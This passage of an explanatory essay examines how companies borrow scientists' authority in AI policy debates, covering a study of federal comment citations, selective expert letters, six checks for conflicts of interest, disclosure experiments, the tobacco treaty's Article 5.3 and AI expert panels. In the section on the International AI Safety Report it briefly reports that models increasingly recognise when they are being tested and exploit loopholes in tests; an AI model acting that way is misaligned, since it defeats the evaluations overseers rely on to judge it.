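An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. California's SB 53 remained in force, and New York enacted a law on frontier models later the same month. In July 2026, Illinois went further than California had by requiring audits. Groups were still asking Congress to override state laws in 2026, and were spending heavily on elections in the hope that it would.

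### What companies send to federal agencies

Agencies, not legislatures, write much of American regulation. An agency publishes a proposal or a list of questions, and anyone can send comments. The agency must consider comments on a proposed rule. If companies were using scientists' authority to win over regulators, the comments would be a natural place to find evidence of it.

For a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues searched for federal requests for comment related to AI and kept 40, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. These requests had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments under two pages long, along with duplicates and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract every source each comment cited, and checked the results against 101 documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter,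 allowing for comment length.

| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | About the same |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times |

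Businesses mostly cited websites, about six times as often as research articles. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. A company can leave legal arguments to its association and write about its own experience, so the low rate for businesses understates how much the industry as a whole cites legal sources when it writes to an agency.

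Companies didn't cite their own work more than other commenters did, although Tran and colleagues had also expected them to, as food companies had in a study of public health policy. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society organisations, compared with ten businesses. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that business commenters "most often refer to their own research", but their table shows that 40% of the works universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. The businesses' citations of their own research do stand out because 64% were to preprints, papers that hadn't yet been through peer review.

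Businesses made little use of scientists' authority in these comments, but that doesn't show whether the comments worked. Many of the 40 requests never led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to measure. The earlier research they cite is mixed. Some studies found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to show a court that they read it.

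Counting citations also misses the kind of authority companies used in California. The Chamber of Commerce cited no study in its letter to Newsom, but it began its case by quoting Newsom himself and ended it by quoting Pelosi.

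## How can borrowed authority be told from independent judgement?

A legislative aide who reads that a famous professor opposes an AI bill can make two mistakes. One is to believe the professor because of the title. An aide who did this in August 2024 would have believed Fei-Fei Li about the "kill switch" in SB 1047 and missed the bill's exception for models outside the developer's control. The other is to reject a claim because somebody profits from it. This is the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its source instead of the reasons for it. Anyone who dismissed the warning about Mythos because Anthropic gained from it would have been wrong about what the model could do.

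A speaker's motive still matters when the reader has only the speaker's word to go on. If a paid consultant would call AI harmless whether or not it was, the statement carries no information. It should not make a reader less worried, and it is a fallacy to become more worried because of it. If the consultant also gives a reason, such as a count of accidents, the reader can check the count, and the fee hardly matters.

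People who accuse others of serving commercial interests can have motives of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose complaints about regulatory capture seem self-serving. A reader who rejected every claim that somebody profits from would have to reject those complaints too, and would soon have no sources left to trust.

### Fifty signatures

Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, and a firm wants 50 of them to sign a letter saying that AI needs no new laws. The firm could find 50 signers whether 5% of the field agreed or 60% did. The public would see the same letter in both cases, so it couldn't tell from the letter how many experts in the field hold that view.

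In a random sample of 50 experts, about 3 would agree with the letter in the first case and about 30 in the second. Even ten experts picked at random would tell a reader more than the firm's 50. The chance that no more than one of the ten agrees is 91% if 5% of the field agrees, but about 0.2% if 60% does.

The letter does rule out a field in which only 1% agree, and a firm that needed all 50 sympathisers would struggle to find them all. But most firms need far fewer than 50, and one is enough for an advertisement.

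The firm could make its letter much more informative by saying how many people it had asked and whether it knew their opinions beforehand. Fifty signatures from 60 experts picked at random would be strong evidence of wide agreement. Firms seldom publish these details, and neither do their opponents, who could also find 50 signatories in either field.

### Six checks

A reader who can't take a random sample can still learn a lot about a single statement. The checks below start with the easiest.

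1. Find the original statement, its date, and what the quotation left out. This can show that the speaker meant something else or wanted a rule that the firm opposes. It can't show that the speaker was right, and an accurate quotation may still be the one in twenty that suited the firm.
2. Find out who paid to spread it. Tax returns and advertising records can show who expected to gain, but not whether the speaker knew about the campaign.
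3. Look up the speaker's shares, board seats, grants and consulting fees. A large tie that the speaker hid is a good reason to stop relying on the speaker's word. Finding no tie proves little, as with the chip maker's generals.
4. Ask whether the speaker held the view before the tie. If so, the money didn't create it, though it may still make the speaker slower to give it up.
5. Ask whether the statement costs the speaker anything. People who contradict their employer or give up income probably mean what they say, but sincere people are often wrong.
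6. Look for people with opposite interests who agree. This is the most useful check, because a shared interest can't explain their agreement. It fails if they all got their information from the same place, as the finance officials who worried about Mythos may have done.

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had helped found Google's AI laboratory, said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. People have quoted this ever since to suggest that fear of AI is silly.

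The biggest problem with using Ng's remark about Mars now is that he made it in 2015, when no program could write a passable essay. His point was that nobody could do useful work on so distant a problem. He also said in an interview that year that universities, companies and governments should discuss what machines would do to jobs, but a firm quoting the remark would probably leave that out.

Ng made the remark at a conference run by the chip maker Nvidia, while he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He risked nothing by saying it, since neither company wanted people to fear AI. He had already worked for Google by then, so the fourth check doesn't show that his judgement was independent, though he had chosen to study AI long before any company hired him.

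Some people with opposite interests agree with Ng. The linguist Emily Bender wants AI companies to have much less power, and she also thinks fears of an AI takeover are misplaced. Her agreement counts in Ng's favour, but their reasons differ. Bender thinks AI is overhyped, while Ng thought the danger was too far away. AI's progress since 2015 has weakened both arguments.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which an international group of experts wrote for governments, warns, for example, that "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". A company that sells tests of AI models could easily quote that on its home page.

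The original passage explains that reliable testing has become harder because models increasingly notice when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This warning applies partly to the company's own product, which would embarrass the company a little. A customer who saw only the quotation might buy more of that product.

Some contributors do have a stake in the subject. One writer works at Apollo Research, which tests models. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the project, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does safety research and may find it easier to raise money when people are worried. But Bengio was publicly warning about AI two years before he founded LawZero, and testers gain little by saying that tests are becoming less reliable.

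The warning is strongest on the last check. AI developers want customers to trust their safety tests, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The warning therefore deserves considerable weight, regardless of one's opinion of the vendor's home page.

The vendor should not add that famous scientists endorse the warning. The senior advisers include both Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about catastrophe, and the text carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent any individual's views.

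### When disclosure backfires

The third check is much easier if speakers have to declare their interests. Virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found, in an experiment with jars of coins, that telling people about a conflict can leave them worse off.

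Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment. Half of the 147 students estimated how much money was in each of six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They earned more for accurate estimates. The other students examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators written advice. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and only some of the estimators they advised learned this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

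| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates (disclosed) | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| From high estimates (not disclosed) | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| From high estimates (disclosed) | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led the conflicted advisers to raise their advice by another $4, but estimators who had been warned of the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who had not. Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

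The table also shows that hiding the conflict did no harm. The error was about the same as with honest advice, because students tended to guess too low and the inflated advice pushed them towards the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered and therefore further off. Cain recognised this awkward result and ran a second experiment with 261 people, in which the estimators guessed house prices. Disclosure had similar effects on what the participants earned.

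Another of Cain's experiments shows how hard it is to ignore a suggested number. He and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, and gave them figures that were either 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

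Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to spot, for example by showing people afterwards that an adviser had given advice outside the possible range. Real advisers are more often biased without knowing it, and this is hard to disprove. The objection is reasonable, but Cain was defending his own experiments against their critics, and the article lists no conflicts of interest.

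Experiments with coin jars are only a rough guide to AI policy. An expert who expects readers to see a declaration of interest might exaggerate to compensate, but can't do so if a journalist discovers the tie afterwards. Cain and Banker also report that people can feel pressured to follow advice after a disclosure because refusing would look like an accusation, and that they feel less pressure when they can refuse unobserved. A senator meeting a lobbyist may therefore find it harder to refuse than a newspaper reader at home, who can ignore an advertisement without offending anyone.

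### Who has to declare what

The machine learning conference NeurIPS told authors in 2025 to declare their funding and any competing interests. Reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, so the declaration appears only in the final version, where it can help readers but not the people who decide what to publish. In May 2026 Birhane and colleagues were still calling for declarations at major conferences, for work on AI's effects on society, and in rulemaking.

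Newsrooms have no common rule for disclosing the conflicts of interest of the AI experts they quote. The code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, says readers should get as much information as possible to judge sources' motives, but it is voluntary. Financial journalism has been stricter. Cain's dissertation describes rules that barred stock analysts from talking to newspapers that didn't disclose the analysts' conflicts. A similar rule for AI would be hard to write, because professors don't need a licence to talk about AI, whereas analysts need one to work for a brokerage.

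Declarations also show how easy it is to find a financial tie. Birhane and colleagues list several funders, including two connected with Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Omidyar's money also helps fund the UN's scientific panel on AI and Tech Policy Press, a website that has published sharp criticism of that panel. The same money can't explain both the panel's report and the criticism of it. A declaration is more useful if it gives amounts and conditions, so that readers can tell a laboratory's main funder from a small one.

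### The tobacco treaty's rule

The tobacco treaty goes further than disclosure. Its Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from WHO, the UN's health agency, explain what this should mean in practice:

- Officials meet the industry only when they strictly need to in order to regulate it, and in public if possible.
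- Officials declare and sell their direct interests in tobacco companies.
- Nobody who works for the industry sits on a government body that sets health policy.
- Governments refuse draft laws from the industry and voluntary codes that it offers in place of binding ones.
- Governments warn the public that the industry uses front groups and individuals to speak for it.

In AI policy, the second of these would have required David Sacks to sell his stakes rather than receive waivers. The third would have kept executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle off the commission that Eric Schmidt chaired.

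Governments have mostly not followed the Article 5.3 guidelines. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) cites an analysis that found they had carried out only 16% of the recommendations. The paper also finds little evidence about how well the measures work in individual countries, even though campaigners hold up Article 5.3 as a model for alcohol and fossil fuels. Article 5.3's clearest success has been to spread the idea that tobacco companies' interests conflict with public health. WHO's *One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses* (2026) reports that the industry's tactics are similar everywhere but governments' defences vary. This finding rests on interviews with six tobacco control advocates, who would be unlikely to play down the industry's activity.

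One difficulty is that the article binds whole governments, but health ministries do most of the work of applying it. The Examination describes a document in which a senior Philippine official asked that the trade department lead the country's part in a working group on tobacco, instead of the health department. The industry also complains of unfairness. In a statement quoted by WHO (2025), Philip Morris International says it supports the article, but that officials misread it and shut out people with no connection to tobacco.

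The guidelines rest on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health. Cigarettes kill people who use them as the makers intend. AI also helps doctors find tumours, and regulators can't write sensible rules for advanced models without learning how they work from the people who build them. For this reason, Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. A full ban on contact would do more harm in AI than in tobacco. Rules that make officials sell their shares and disclose their meetings don't have this drawback.

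A government that copied the exclusion rule would also have to decide whom to exclude. If it kept AI developers off its committees but admitted companies that sell audits and security, it would hear mainly from people who benefit from alarm about AI.

None of this would stop the chip maker from quoting its retired general, who has never taken its money or asked officials for anything.

### Panels that choose experts in advance

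Choosing experts before anyone knows what they will conclude reduces the selection problem. Governments nominate the advisers who review the *International AI Safety Report*, and the chair appoints its writers. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the auditing firm Deloitte, commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, and the writers decided what to do with the comments.

The rules on contributors' interests are less detailed. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out principles for the first edition, including that reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. It doesn't specify how a writer should declare an interest or when a writer should step aside. The 2026 edition's list of contributors gives their employers, but not their shares or consulting fees.

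The UN's new panel of 40 experts has a stricter disclosure rule on paper. A June draft (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. By August, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required candidates to disclose them and appointees to keep their disclosures up to date. The terms also allowed no more than two members from the same country or organisation. According to Minkara, some members come from the private sector. The tobacco guidelines would not allow members who had worked for the industry in question.

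The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and the panel's first report didn't include them. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a similar committee, with rules on when members must withdraw. They also say that the missing declarations are not evidence of capture.

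Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report gives more space to catastrophic risks than to existing harms, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. This criticism may be fair, but they study AI's effects on society and might be expected to want more space for those. Declaring shares would not reveal either preference. A rule for choosing members from different fields would do more to balance them.

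Their most useful complaint is that the panel doesn't disclose how many members disagreed with each finding. Its report presents a broad consensus and includes only the caveat that "no member endorses every point", so a reader can't tell whether two members rejected a particular finding or nineteen did. If the panel published those numbers, a firm could still quote whichever finding suited it, but anyone could look up how many of the 40 members had agreed with that finding.
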